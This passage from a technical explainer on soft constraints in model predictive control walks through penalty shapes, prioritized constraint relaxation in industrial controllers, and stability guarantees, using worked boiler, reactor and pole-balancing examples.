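Exactness applies to each planning problem separately, so it does not keep the car from passing the 10-metre mark. Suppose the car again plans two steps ahead from 0 m and 4 m/s, but now minimizes the sum of (v − 4)² over the two predicted speeds plus an L1 penalty for exceeding the position limit.

The first plan is still to cruise. It incurs no penalty, so it is exact at any weight, and raising the weight would not make the car brake. The car then overruns the mark by at least 4 m, although its plan was exact at the only step where the hard-constrained problem had a solution.

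The terminal constraint prevents this, and it can also be soft. Suppose the controller also adds to its objective the penalty weight times the distance in metres by which the plan's final stopping point, p + v(v + 1)/2, exceeds 10. The speeds are whole numbers, so the convex theorem does not apply, but there are few enough plans to compare directly. For each step of the safe path, the table gives the weight above which the softened plan is the same as the hard-constrained one.

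| Time (s) | Position, speed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4, 3 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 7, 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 9, 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 10, 0 | 7 |

With a weight of 2, the first plan is exact and the car brakes, but the second plan is not exact, so the car continues at 3 m/s and can no longer stop before 13 m. With any weight above 7, every plan matches the hard-constrained controller's, and the car stops at 10 m.

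In general, the hard-constrained and softened controllers behave identically if the hard-constrained one is recursively feasible, the model is exact, and the penalty weight exceeds the threshold at every state along the trajectory. They differ once a disturbance takes the system to a state where only the softened problem has a solution.

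## How does the shape of the slack penalty decide which violations occur?

Exactness concerns only states from which the controller can meet every limit. When some violation is unavoidable, the shape of the penalty determines which limits the controller breaks, by how much and for how long.

### Two rooms and a weak chiller

Suppose a chiller is 6 kilowatts short of what two rooms need to stay within their temperature limits. Each degree that room 1 is above its limit reduces the cooling it needs by 1 kilowatt. Room 2 is larger, so each degree reduces its need by 2 kilowatts. The slacks ε₁ and ε₂, in degrees, must therefore satisfy ε₁ + 2ε₂ ≥ 6. The table gives the result if the penalty outweighs the rest of the objective.

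| Penalty on | Room 1 (ε₁) | Room 2 (ε₂) | Total | Sum of squares | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the violations (L1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Sum of squared violations | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Largest violation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The L1 penalty concentrates the whole violation in room 2. Saving a kilowatt warms room 1 by one degree but room 2 by only half a degree, and this ratio stays the same however warm room 2 gets.

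The quadratic penalty spreads the violation across both rooms, because the first fraction of a degree over either limit adds almost no penalty. Each room's violation is proportional to the cooling saved per degree, so room 2's is twice as large.

A penalty on the largest violation evens out violations across constraints. Once room 2 is two degrees too warm, room 1 can also be two degrees too warm without increasing the penalty.

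The L1 result can also change abruptly. If the weight on room 2 is 1.9 times the weight on room 1, the L1 penalty still gives (0, 3), but at 2.1 times it gives (6, 0). With the same change in weights, the quadratic penalty only moves from about (1.93, 2.03) to (2.07, 1.97). The figure of 2 kilowatts per degree comes from a model, so near the switching point a small modelling error can move the entire violation from one room to the other.

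Morari, Borrelli and colleagues (2019) use the mixed penalty in practice in *Predictive Control for Linear and Hybrid Systems*. With a linear weight of 2 and a squared weight of 1 for both rooms, the violations are (0.8, 2.6). With the same squared weight and a linear weight of 6 or more, they are (0, 3) again. A designer who raises the linear weight to make the penalty exact therefore has to raise the squared weight too, or the mixed penalty will behave like a plain L1 penalty.

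When limits have different units, the designer also needs a common scale. Afonso and Galvão suggest starting from *Bryson's rule*, which sets the weights so that each weight times its variable's admissible range is about the same. They then make the slack weights about ten times larger. To apply the rule to a slack, the designer must first choose the largest acceptable violation, such as the gap between an operating limit and the physical limit beyond it.

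### Size against duration

The same choice arises between the steps of a single plan. It is hardest for plants with an inverse response, because the action that ends a violation makes it worse at first. In a boiler drum, for example, cold feedwater collapses steam bubbles, so the water level falls before it rises.

Suppose the level is 9 mm below its minimum and will stay there without extra water. Each unit of extra feedwater lowers the level by 1 mm at the next step and raises it by 3 mm at the step after that, a net gain of 2 mm. If the controller adds u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the shortfalls are:

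- d₁ = 9 + u₁
- d₂ = 9 − 2u₁ + u₂
- d₃ = 9 − 2u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃

Dividing d₂ by 3, d₃ by 9 and so on, and then adding everything up, makes the water terms cancel, because 1 − 2/3 − 2/9 − 2/27 − … = 0. This leaves 9 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …), which is 13.5. A slack is never smaller than the shortfall it covers, so every plan with bounded inputs must satisfy

ε₁ + ε₂/3 + ε₃/9 + … ≥ 13.5

This condition has the same form as the one for the two rooms, and the three penalties follow the same pattern.

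| Penalty on | Shortfall at steps 1 to 4 (mm) | Total over all steps (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the violations (L1) | 13.5, 0, 0, 0 | 13.5 |
| Sum of squared violations | 12, 4, 1.33, 0.44 | 18 |
| Largest violation | 9, 9, 9, 9 | no limit |

With the L1 penalty, the controller adds 4.5 units of water at once and accepts a short, deep dip. With the quadratic penalty, it adds 3 units and then less at each step, so the violation shrinks to a third of its previous size each time. With a penalty on the largest violation, it adds no water, because any extra water would raise the worst shortfall above 9 mm.

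Shortening the violation makes its peak larger. The peak shortfall is at least 13.5 mm if the violation must end after one step, at least about 10.1 mm if it may last two steps, and at least about 9.3 mm if it may last three. In a plant without an inverse response, prompt action usually shortens a violation without deepening it, so the conflict between duration and peak is much milder.

In 1995, Alex Zheng and Manfred Morari proposed penalizing the largest violation over the horizon. Løvaas, Seron and Goodwin write in *Robust Output-Feedback MPC with Soft State Constraints* that Scokaert and Rawlings showed in 1999 that this penalty can perform poorly and be hard to tune, especially for plants with an inverse response. The boiler illustrates the problem, because with this penalty only the other terms in the objective can make its controller add water. Raising the penalty weight to enforce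 the limit more strictly makes the controller even less likely to do so.

Scokaert and Rawlings instead penalized the violations at every step, usually by their squares, so a long violation incurs a larger penalty than a short one of the same size. In principle this requires a slack at every future step. Løvaas and colleagues point out that a solver can drop slacks only beyond some horizon, and that the horizon needed depends on the current state and may grow without bound. Their method uses a fixed number of slacks and one more vector that covers all later violations.

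Commercial software may still penalize only the peak violation. In *MPC*, a question on the website of the software company MathWorks, a user cites the guide to its predictive control toolbox, which describes a single slack variable for the worst violation. The user infers that the penalty does not depend on how many limits are broken or for how long. If so, an output that is unavoidably 9 units past its limit at the first step can stay up to 9 units past it for the rest of the plan without increasing the penalty. According to MathWorks, users can soften every constraint except the one that keeps the slack non-negative, so this one variable may cover many limits.

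### Minimal time or a soft constraint?

A minimal-time strategy prioritizes returning to the limits as early as possible over everything else, whereas a soft constraint trades off violations against the rest of the objective.

If the two slacks in ε₁ + 2ε₂ ≥ 6 belonged to successive time steps rather than two rooms, a minimal-time strategy would choose (6, 0), because this ends the violation one step sooner. The L1 penalty would choose (0, 3), which halves both the peak violation and the total.

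Several plans for the boiler achieve the earliest possible return, at step 2. Adding 4.5 units of water gives a first shortfall of 13.5 mm, and adding 6 units gives 15 mm. Scokaert and Rawlings's version of the strategy chooses the plan with the smallest peak, so it would add 4.5 units.

Afonso and Galvão compared the two approaches on a simulated mass that starts at rest at position 1.5. Its position should be within 0.5 of zero and its speed within 0.1, and its acceleration cannot exceed 0.01. Even at full acceleration, the mass needs 15 steps to get inside the position limit. By then it is moving at 0.15, so the quickest way to satisfy the position limit breaks the speed limit. The minimal-time controller started braking earlier than the soft-constrained one, which helps explain why it returned to the limits faster.

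This comparison probably understates what a soft constraint can do. Afonso and Galvão cite Scokaert and Rawlings's argument that penalizing the sum of squared violations, rather than the peak, shortens violations. But as printed, Afonso and Galvão's formula has only one slack per limit for the whole horizon, so it penalizes the square of the worst violation and ignores how long the violation lasts.

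### Penalties and feedback

Earlier, de Oliveira and Biegler (1994) compared how L1, quadratic and largest-violation penalties affect stability in *Constraint handing and stability properties of model‐predictive control*. They began with hard constraints and found that an active limit on an output can change how the controller responds to the state, and that certain combinations of active limits make the system unstable however the controller is tuned.

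In the boiler, for example, cutting the feedwater raises the level at first, so a controller with a hard limit can remove the 9 mm shortfall at the next step by cutting 9 units. But the cut lowers the level later, so the controller then has to cut 27 units, then 81. Each plan keeps the level exactly at the minimum until the valve reaches the end of its range.

De Oliveira and Biegler found that the three soft penalties lead to very similar control laws, so engineers can largely reuse the tuning guidelines for controllers without constraints. They favoured the L1 penalty because it has the same stability characteristics as the unconstrained controller. When the plan exceeds a limit, the L1 penalty's slope is constant, so the penalty shifts the input by a fixed amount without changing how strongly the input responds to the state. A quadratic penalty's slope grows with the violation, so it does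 change the response. Their analysis assumes that the set of active limits stays fixed, but in a real controller that set changes.

### Weights that change along the plan

Hovd and Braatz kept the penalty on the largest violation but made its weights depend on the time step. In the boiler example, suppose the weight on the shortfall doubles at every step. The controller makes the weighted shortfalls equal, so the shortfall halves at every step, giving 11.25, 5.63, 2.81 and 1.41 mm. If the weight triples instead, the shortfalls are 12, 4, 1.33 and 0.44 mm, the same as with the quadratic penalty. The faster the weights grow, the closer the plan gets to the L1 result, so the designer can use the growth rate to balance the size of the violation against its duration.

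In this example, the next plan continues along the same path if the weights restart from 1. Hovd and Braatz sought this agreement between predicted and actual behaviour in two simulated plants, each with several inputs and outputs and an inverse response. They report that it reduced violations of the output limits.

### Soft bands around a target

Soft limits can also make a controller less sensitive to errors in its model. Prasath and Jørgensen, in *Soft Constraints for Robust MPC of Uncertain Systems*, place soft limits on either side of the target. The penalty is almost zero inside this band and grows quadratically outside it. The small penalty inside the band still brings the output to the target eventually.

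Suppose an output is 3 units above its target, and the plant responds twice as strongly as the model predicts. A controller designed to remove the whole error in one step will move the output to −3, then back to 3, and so on indefinitely. With a band of 1 unit on either side of the target, it corrects only for the 2 units outside the band. The output then moves 4 units to −1, the edge of the band, where the controller makes almost no further correction.

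Prasath and Jørgensen tested the band in simulations where the plant differed from the model in its gain (2 instead of 1), its delay (3 or 7 instead of 5), one of its time constants (2 instead of 5) or the term that shapes its initial response. In each case, the controller with the band moved the input less and kept the output closer to the target than an ordinary quadratic controller did. When the model was correct but the measurements were noisy, the controller with the band again moved the input much less, and the output was almost the same with either controller.

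The ordinary controller in these tests penalized input changes only lightly, with a weight of 0.001 compared with 1 on output errors. Raising the weight on input changes might have achieved part of the improvement without a band, but this was not tested.

Prasath, Recke and colleagues, in *Application of Soft Constrained MPC to a Cement Mill Circuit*, then applied the method to a detailed simulator used to train cement mill operators. A large change in the hardness of the clinker, the material that the mill grinds, reduced the plant's gains to between about a third and a half of their modelled values. The outputs were roughly as good with either controller, but the method moved the inputs more gently, which reduces wear. The benefit may have been smaller because a plant with lower gains than modelled responds more weakly to each correction, so it is less prone to the overshooting that a band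 prevents.

### Matching the penalty to the harm

To choose a shape, a designer has to know how harm depends on the violation. If every unit of excess does the same damage at every moment, as when each extra degree wastes the same amount of energy per hour, harm is proportional to the total violation, which the L1 penalty measures. If doubling the excess more than doubles the damage, a quadratic penalty is a better approximation. If only the worst moment matters, as with a pipe that may burst, the designer should penalize the peak, but then needs another way to bring the system back within its limits, such as weights that increase along the plan.

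Harm can also depend only on how long a violation lasts, as with a fine for every hour outside a permit. None of the three penalties measures duration alone. A count of the hours in violation does, but it is not convex, because an hour with an excess of 0.01 adds as much to the count as an hour with an excess of 10. A minimal-time strategy matches this kind of harm more closely than the three penalties do.

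A variable can need a different penalty shape at its lower limit than at its upper one. Prasath and colleagues explain that a cement mill with too little material in it wears out its steel balls and uses more energy per tonne, and both effects add up for as long as the mill runs that way. With too much material, the product becomes too coarse, and in extreme cases the mill plugs and operators have to stop the plant to clear it. An L1 penalty would suit the lower limit, and a penalty on the peak would suit the upper one. The controller can't measure the amount of material directly, so it relies on the power drawn by the elevator that lifts the ground cement. The relation between the two changes with the hardness of the clinker, and the power at which the mill plugs changes with it. A fixed limit on power may therefore be too high for some batches.

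## In what order do industrial controllers give up constraints?

Industrial controllers generally treat the limits on their actuators as hard. When limits on outputs conflict, many controllers protect them in an order of importance that an engineer has set in advance. The engineer then doesn't have to decide how many degrees of temperature are worth one bar of pressure, but the controller may violate a lower-ranked limit by a lot to bring a higher-ranked one slightly closer to being met.

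### Why actuator limits stay hard

Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, compared commercial products using vendor data collected from mid-1999 onward. The vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, and about two thirds of those with a stated industry were in oil refining. Every product let engineers set hard limits on each input's range and rate of change.

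Controllers keep input limits for two reasons. The first is physical, as with the room heater. Afonso and Galvão point out that a valve cannot open beyond 100%. The second is that the controller chooses the inputs itself, so it can always keep them within their limits, which it cannot always do for outputs. Qin and Badgwell add that the input limits must be sensible. For example, if a valve is at 90% and can move only 10 points per step, it cannot meet a new maximum of 60% at the next step.

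Some input limits, however, are only preferences. *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* (Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues, 2001) gives one valve a hard range of 40% to 80% and a soft (“relaxable”) limit at 55%. Temperatures can also have two levels of limit. The vapour at the top of the paper's distillation column should stay between 106.5 and 107.5 °C, with hard limits at 106 and 108 °C.

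### What commercial products did

In 1983, engineers at Shell described a controller that included hard limits on inputs and outputs in a quadratic program but had no clear way to recover when the limits conflicted. Qin and Badgwell consider soft constraints an incomplete remedy, because the controller then violates every limit to some extent, even those it should never violate. This is a fair description of the quadratic penalty, which commercial controllers typically used, but not always of an L1 penalty. One product, Aspen Target, used an exact L1 penalty for its output limits.

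The next generation of products, from the late 1980s, let engineers rank constraints. The ranking also helped when the plant changed during operation. If a valve reaches the end of its range or an operator takes it over, the controller may have fewer inputs than outputs to control, and it then has to give up some requirements.

At each step, most of the products solved one problem to find the *steady-state targets*, the values at which the plant should settle, and a second to plan how to reach them. The table shows how the six linear products handled output limits.

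| Product | Output limits in the plan | What it ranked |
|---|---|---|
| DMC-plus | Approximated by a target at the limit | Outputs, when setting steady-state targets |
| RMPCT | Soft | No ranking listed |
| HIECON | Hard or soft | Hard output limits in the plan |
| PFC | Hard or soft | Hard output limits in the plan |
| Connoisseur | Soft | Constraints in the plan |
| SMOC | Soft | Outputs, when setting steady-state targets |

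DMC-plus approximated a soft constraint by setting a target at the output's limit and increasing the weight on that target as the output approached it. HIECON and PFC dropped low-ranked output limits when the problem had no solution.

Some products also switched themselves off. DMC-plus did so, with a warning, if a large disturbance prevented an output such as a tank level from settling. Qin and Badgwell suggest using a soft constraint here, so that the controller would stay on and control the process as well as possible until conditions improved. Both DMC-plus and RMPCT switched off immediately if the measurement of a critical output failed.

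### Ranked relaxation step by step

Dropping a limit allows the plan to violate it by any amount. *Ranked relaxation* instead keeps each violation as small as the more important limits allow:

1. Minimize the violation of the most important limit, subject to the hard constraints.
2. Add a hard constraint that keeps this violation at its minimum, then minimize the violation of the next limit.
3. Repeat down the ranking.
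4. Use any remaining freedom to minimize the ordinary objective.

The result is the *lexicographic minimum* of the violations. A smaller violation of the first limit is better however large the other violations are, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match.

For example, suppose one valve sends cooling water to a reactor. At an opening of u percent, the reactor's temperature is 90 − 0.1u °C and the pressure left for other users of the water is 6 − 0.04u bar. The temperature should be at most 82 °C, which requires u ≥ 80. The pressure should be at least 4 bar, which requires u ≤ 50.

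| Rule | Valve opening | Temperature excess | Pressure shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature ranked first | 80% | 0 °C | 1.2 bar |
| Pressure ranked first | 50% | 3 °C | 0 bar |
| Quadratic penalty, equal weights | 75.9% | 0.41 °C | 1.03 bar |

When temperature ranks first, step 1 allows any opening from 80% to 100%, and step 2 selects 80% because it lowers the pressure least. A controller that dropped the pressure limit could use any opening in that range, including 100%, where the pressure would fall short by 2 bar.

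Now suppose a hot day raises the temperature by 3 degrees at every valve opening. Meeting the temperature limit would require an opening of 110%, but the valve has a hard limit of 100%. Ranked relaxation opens the valve fully and leaves the reactor 1 degree too warm. It does not go back to protecting the pressure, even though the temperature limit is already broken.

A controller that drops limits from the bottom of the ranking also gives up the lowest-ranked limit when that limit is unrelated to the conflict, which does not help resolve the conflict. Ranked relaxation would keep that limit.

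### A sequence of optimizations

The most direct implementation solves one problem per priority level. In *Designing model predictive controllers with prioritised constraints and objectives*, Kerrigan and Maciejowski show that each problem in the sequence is convex for objectives typical of linear predictive control. DMC-plus set its steady-state targets similarly, and engineers could give several outputs the same priority to spread the error among them.

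The method also has applications outside process control. The manual for RiverWare, a program for modelling rivers and reservoirs, calls the second step "freezing" because it prevents lower priorities from undoing what higher ones have achieved. O'Dwyer, De Tommasi and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritised objectives for model predictive control of building heating systems*, ranked energy use and comfort instead of balancing them with weights, and tested the controller on a simulated building.

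Solving a sequence of optimizations needs no preparation, so an engineer can change the ranking from one time step to the next. But a new ranking can leave the controller without a solution. *Lexicographic multi-objective MPC for constrained nonlinear systems with changing objective prioritization* addresses this problem with more general terminal constraints. The sequence can also take a lot of computation, since a ranking with 185 levels may require 185 optimizations before the controller can plan its inputs.

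### Integer variables

Tyler and Morari (1999), in *Propositional logic in control and monitoring problems*, used integer variables to express priorities. In a simple version of this idea, a variable δᵢ equals 1 if limit i holds and 0 if it may fail. The constraint

gᵢ(x) ≤ M(1 − δᵢ)

enforces the limit when δᵢ = 1 and, if M is large enough, has no effect when δᵢ = 0. With three limits, the optimizer can maximize 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃. Each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it, so the optimizer never gives up a limit to save any number of less important ones.

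These variables record only whether a limit holds. In the reactor example with temperature first, every opening from 80% to 100% gives δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, so the controller needs another term to keep the pressure shortfall small. On the hot day, the temperature limit cannot be met, and a controller using only these variables would then meet the pressure limit even though this makes the temperature violation worse.

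Integer variables can express logical rules, such as a limit that applies only while a certain pump is running, but they can make the problem slow to solve. Ranking each limit separately at each step of the plan takes one integer variable per limit and step, and the time to find the best combination can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Long and Gatzke (2007), in *Hard Constraints for Prioritized Objective Nonlinear MPC*, note that prioritized methods can require solving complex mixed-integer problems, and propose using hard constraints on variables instead.

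### One linear program with weights computed in advance

Textbooks have long used very large weights to express priorities. McGraw-Hill's *Preemptive Goal Programming* (2021) gives first-priority goals penalty weights that share a factor M, much like the big-M method. A finite weight can be enough to enforce these priorities too.

In the reactor example, let s₁ be the temperature excess in degrees and s₂ the pressure shortfall in bar, and let the controller minimize w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. Between openings of 50% and 80%, each additional percentage point reduces s₁ by 0.1 and increases s₂ by 0.04. The controller protects the temperature first if 0.1w₁ > 0.04w₂. With w₂ = 1, any w₁ above 0.4 reproduces the ranking.

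This threshold is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint in step 2 of ranked relaxation, where the controller minimizes s₂ while keeping s₁ at its minimum. Allowing one more degree of excess would let the valve close by 10 points and reduce the pressure shortfall by 0.4 bar, so the multiplier is 0.4 bar per degree. Because s₁ can never be below its minimum, w₁s₁ equals a constant plus w₁ times the amount by which s₁ exceeds that minimum, which makes it an L1 penalty on the step 2 constraint. For such a penalty to be exact, its weight must exceed the multiplier.

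With more limits, the engineer can set the weights from the bottom up. The lowest-ranked limit gets a weight of 1, and each higher limit gets a weight larger than its multiplier in the problem of minimizing the weighted violations of the limits below it.

The same weights must also work at every state for which the relaxed problem has a solution. In the earlier examples with quadratic objectives, the multiplier could grow without bound as the state changed. Here the violations enter the objective linearly, and the measured state only shifts the limits. For example, the multiplier on the hot day is still 0.4. In general, a finite list of multipliers covers all states for a linear program of this kind, so a finite weight can exceed them all. *Optimal prioritized infeasibility handling in model predictive control* (2001), which sets out the theory behind the method, shows that when every constraint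 has a different priority, a single linear program with suitable weights can replace the sequence of linear programs.

To find the weights, Vada and colleagues divide the possible states into regions. Within each region, the same set of variables, called a *basis*, determines the solution of the linear program. Each basis puts linear conditions on the weights. The algorithm moves between neighbouring regions until it has covered all the states, then picks weights that satisfy all the conditions. During operation, the controller solves one linear program to find the smallest violations, then solves its usual quadratic program with the limits loosened by those amounts.

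### The simulated fractionator

Vada and colleagues tested this method on a model of a refinery column that separates gasoline and diesel. The model has four temperatures and five valves, and the controller acts every 30 seconds. It can relax nine limits, four on temperatures and five on valves, and the temperature limits all rank above the valve limits.

The four temperature limits each apply at 40 steps of the plan, and the five valve limits each apply at 5. Ranking each limit at each step gives 4 × 40 + 5 × 5 = 185 priority levels. For each limit, later steps rank above earlier ones, so the controller accepts an early violation if that avoids a later one.

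| Version | Priority levels | Bases | Time to compute the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature limits at 40 steps | 185 | 167 | About 76 minutes |
| The same, with one level per limit | 9 | 243 | Not given |
| Temperature limits at 5 steps | 45 | 45 | Under 1 minute |

The times are for a 450 MHz Pentium computer. The version with 9 levels needed almost 50% more bases than the version with 185, so merging levels did not simplify the search. Checking the temperature limits over fewer steps helped much more. All three versions gave the same result in the simulation.

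In the full version, 179 of the 185 weights stayed at their minimum of 1, and the largest was 113.9. If an engineer instead made each weight ten times the next, the largest would be 10¹⁸⁴. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the lowest priorities would be lost to rounding.

The simulated disturbance moved all four temperatures exactly to their hard limits. The first plan violated the second- and third-ranked limits at its first step and the ninth at its first two steps. After one minute, all the relaxable limits held. The limits ranked fourth to eighth held throughout, because relaxing them would not have reduced violations of the more important limits.

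This result comes from one disturbance on a linear model, and Vada and colleagues give no running times for the alternatives. They expect the extra linear program to take less computation than the quadratic program the controller solves anyway. Their method also assumes that the problem has a solution once all relaxable limits are removed, but a larger disturbance could leave it without one.

The weights depend on the model, the ranking and the available valves. If a valve fails or an operator changes the ranking, the old weights may no longer give the right order. Engineers could prepare weights for likely failures, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

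### When a strict ranking gives bad results

Suppose deposits in the reactor's cooling system make the water much less effective, so that the temperature is 83 − 0.001u °C. The reactor will be too warm however far the valve opens. If temperature ranks first, the controller opens the valve fully. Compared with an opening of 50%, this cools the reactor by only 0.05 degrees and leaves the other users 2 bar short.

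Vada and colleagues give a more extreme example of lexicographic order. Violations of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000 rank as better than violations of 0.10, 0.011 and 0, so the controller would let the third violation rise from 0 to 10,000 to reduce the second by 0.001.

A moderate penalty weight avoids this. With w₂ = 1, the temperature weight must now exceed 40 to reproduce the ranking. With a temperature weight of 10, the controller gives up at most 10 bar per degree, so it leaves the valve at 50%. On a clean exchanger, the same weight still protects the temperature first, because each degree takes only 0.4 bar.

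Engineers can also loosen the ranking itself. FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions*, a manual page for optimization software, describes a method that lets each result worsen by a set amount or percentage when the optimizer moves to the next goal. An allowance of 0.05 degrees would keep the reactor's valve at 50%. A percentage allowance would permit no worsening when the smallest possible violation is zero. *Lexicographic optimization based MPC* (Anilkumar, Padhiyar and Moudgalya, 2016) also modifies the constraint that protects higher priorities, to improve how well the controller tracks its targets.

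Vada and colleagues suggest ranking only the most important limits and using ordinary soft constraints for the rest. But they recommend a strict ranking for alarm and shutdown limits that can be relaxed, because penalty weights that protect those limits from every starting state are hard to find by hand.

The ranking can also be wrong. In the fractionator, it assumes that gasoline is worth more than diesel and a high production rate matters more than saving energy. If diesel becomes worth more than gasoline, the controller will keep protecting gasoline until someone changes the ranking.

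A single rank per variable can also be too crude, because a small pressure shortfall may be harmless while a large one stops a pump. The engineer can give the pressure two limits, one at 4 bar ranked below the temperature limit and one at 2.5 bar ranked above it. On the hot day, the controller would then stop opening the valve at 87.5% and accept a temperature excess of 2.25 degrees instead of 1.

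## What stability and safety guarantees survive softening?

A soft-constrained controller can always compute a plan, but following successive plans may not bring the system to its target. A controller is *stable* if a system that starts near the target stays near it and eventually settles there. The usual proof of stability relies on the terminal constraint, so it fails if the designer softens that constraint along with the others. Several schemes recover a guarantee under different assumptions.

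### The standard stability proof

Suppose a motor balances a pole. Without the motor, the pole's tilt x doubles at each step. The motor can change the next tilt by an amount u of up to 6 degrees in either direction, so the next tilt is 2x − u. The tilt should stay within 3 degrees of upright.

A known controller, u = 1.5x, halves the tilt at each step. Starting from any tilt of up to 3 degrees, it satisfies both limits, so these tilts can serve as the terminal set. The predictive controller minimizes the sum of the squared tilts along its plan, plus a terminal cost for everything after the plan ends. Under the known controller, the squared tilts from x onwards add up to x²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)x², so we use this as the terminal cost.

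The proof extends the old plan by one step, as the argument for recursive feasibility did, and then compares costs:

1. Let V be the cost of the optimal plan from the current tilt x₀. Once the controller has applied the first input, the rest of the plan costs V − x₀².
2. Extend the plan by one step of the known controller. If the old plan ended at a tilt of z, this adds z² and replaces the terminal cost (4/3)z² with (4/3)(z/2)², or z²/3. The changes cancel.
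3. The extended plan respects every limit and costs V − x₀². The new optimal plan costs no more than that.

The optimal cost therefore falls by at least x₀² at every step. Since it can't go below zero, the tilt must shrink to zero. A function of the state that keeps falling in this way until the system reaches its target is called a *Lyapunov function*.

### Where the proof breaks

Zeilinger and colleagues identify two ways the proof can fail once the terminal constraint has a slack, even if the model is exact.

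The plan may end where the known controller exceeds the input limits. At a tilt of 5 degrees, the controller would need u = 7.5, so the extended plan in step 3 is not admissible. The motor can still save the pole from there, because a full correction reduces the tilt to 4 degrees. From 6 degrees it no longer can. At 7 degrees, the tilt grows to 8 and then 10 degrees even with full corrections. The softened problem still has a solution at each of these tilts, including those from which the motor cannot save the pole.

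The proof can also fail where the known controller respects the input limits but violates the state limits, because the added step then incurs a slack penalty. Suppose a moving mass is within its position limit now, but its plan ends 3 units beyond the limit, and one more step of the known controller would leave it 2 units beyond. The extended plan drops a state with no violation and adds one with a violation of 2, so an L1 penalty of weight ρ raises the total penalty by 2ρ. If the first step's ordinary cost was 5, the extended plan costs more than the old one at any weight above 2.5. The system may still be stable, but this proof doesn't establish it.

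Both problems disappear if the terminal set stays hard and only the earlier states are soft. However, a controller that plans one step ahead could then start only from tilts of up to 4.5 degrees, although the motor can save the pole from any tilt below 6 degrees. A longer horizon reduces this gap, but Zeilinger and colleagues warn that an unstable system might need an extremely long one.

### Plants that settle by themselves

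If a plant returns to rest without any control, the known controller can apply zero input. This respects the input limits from every state, so no terminal constraint is needed.

Zheng and Morari's 1995 scheme, with hard input limits and soft output limits, is stable for such plants. Its penalty on the largest violation covers the whole infinite future, so dropping the first step cannot raise the penalty and the stability proof still holds. In the boiler example, the same penalty allowed a violation to continue indefinitely, but the theorem does not cover the boiler because its level does not recover by itself. Zeilinger and colleagues report that the result extends to such marginally stable plants if the horizon is long enough, but that a suitable length is hard to choose in practice.

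Scokaert and Rawlings's penalty on the violations at every step also gives a stable controller. But Løvaas and colleagues warn that the system may become unstable if the solver drops the slacks too early in the plan. Their own scheme is stable at any horizon length for plants that settle by themselves. The extra vector that covers later violations follows the plant's uncontrolled dynamics, so it shrinks as the plant settles. They also prove that the total cost over all future steps, including the squared violations, never exceeds the cost of the first plan. They give a condition on the cost weights that ensures stability for a plant with model error and incomplete measurements.

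### Hard limits that destabilize a system

Hard limits on outputs can cause instability, as in the boiler, where each cut in feedwater had to be three times the last. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* recommends softening performance limits for this reason. It treats the softening weights as uncertain and chooses the degree of softening by solving a robust stability problem. According to Zeilinger and colleagues, in 1993 Zafiriou and Chiou derived a condition on the weight of a quadratic penalty that guarantees stability for plants with one input and one output.

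A modified boiler shows why the weight matters. Suppose a shortfall d in the water level now halves at each step by itself, while extra feedwater u has the same delayed effect as before:

next d = d/2 + u − 3 × (previous u)

A controller that looks one step ahead chooses the adjustment u that minimizes u² plus μ times the squared shortfall at the next step. While the level is too low, each adjustment is a fixed multiple of the previous one.

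| Penalty weight μ | Size of each adjustment relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| Hard limit | 3 |

The adjustments die out only if the weight is below 0.25. Raising the weight past that to enforce the limit more strictly would make this system unstable. A longer horizon can help a soft-constrained controller, because the plan then includes the delayed effect of each cut. It does not help if the limit on the next level is hard, since cutting the feedwater is the only way to meet that limit.

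### Two kinds of slack

The 2014 scheme by Zeilinger and colleagues restores the proof for unstable systems too. It keeps a hard terminal set but makes it larger, and splits the slack into two parts.

The larger terminal set enforces only the input limits. For the pole, this raises the largest allowed final tilt from 3 degrees to 4, where the known controller applies its full 6 degrees of correction. The scheme also uses an artificial reference, which may break the state limits. For example, a constant correction of 3 degrees holds the pole at a tilt of 3 degrees. Around this reference, the known controller becomes u = 3 + 1.5(x − 3), which respects the input limit up to a tilt of 5 degrees. A plan may therefore end at 5 degrees, so a one-step plan can start from 5.5.

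One slack applies to the whole plan and loosens the state limits just enough to allow for everything the known controller could do after the plan ends. Each step before the end also has its own slack for any further violation.

Suppose the pole starts at 5.5 degrees and the one-step plan ends at 5, with the reference at 3. The known controller then keeps the tilt between 1 and 5 degrees, so the shared slack is 2. The starting tilt is 2.5 degrees beyond the 3-degree limit, so it needs 0.5 of its own slack in addition to the shared 2. After one step, the extended plan drops the penalty for a 2.5-degree violation and adds one for a 2-degree violation.

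In general, the added step needs only the shared slack, while the dropped step needed the shared slack and possibly some of its own. The total penalty therefore cannot rise, and the optimal cost falls as in the standard proof. (An earlier version, by Zeilinger, Jones and Morari, in *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC*, loosened the limits to contain the entire terminal set, which could require more slack than the plan's actual endpoint did.)

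The system must also reach the real target instead of settling at the artificial reference. Zeilinger and colleagues prove that when the state is close to the reference, moving the reference slightly towards the target lowers the cost without requiring more slack. With an exact model and no disturbances, the system then converges to the target from every state in the feasible region, where the problem has a solution. A long enough horizon can extend this region to cover any chosen polytope within the set of states from which the input limits allow recovery. For the pole, this region can extend as close to 6 degrees as the designer wants.

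With disturbances, the scheme is *input-to-state stable*, meaning that the effect of the starting state fades and the remaining deviation is bounded by a function of the largest disturbance. This guarantee applies only in a region that the disturbances cannot push the system out of, and that region shrinks as the disturbances grow.

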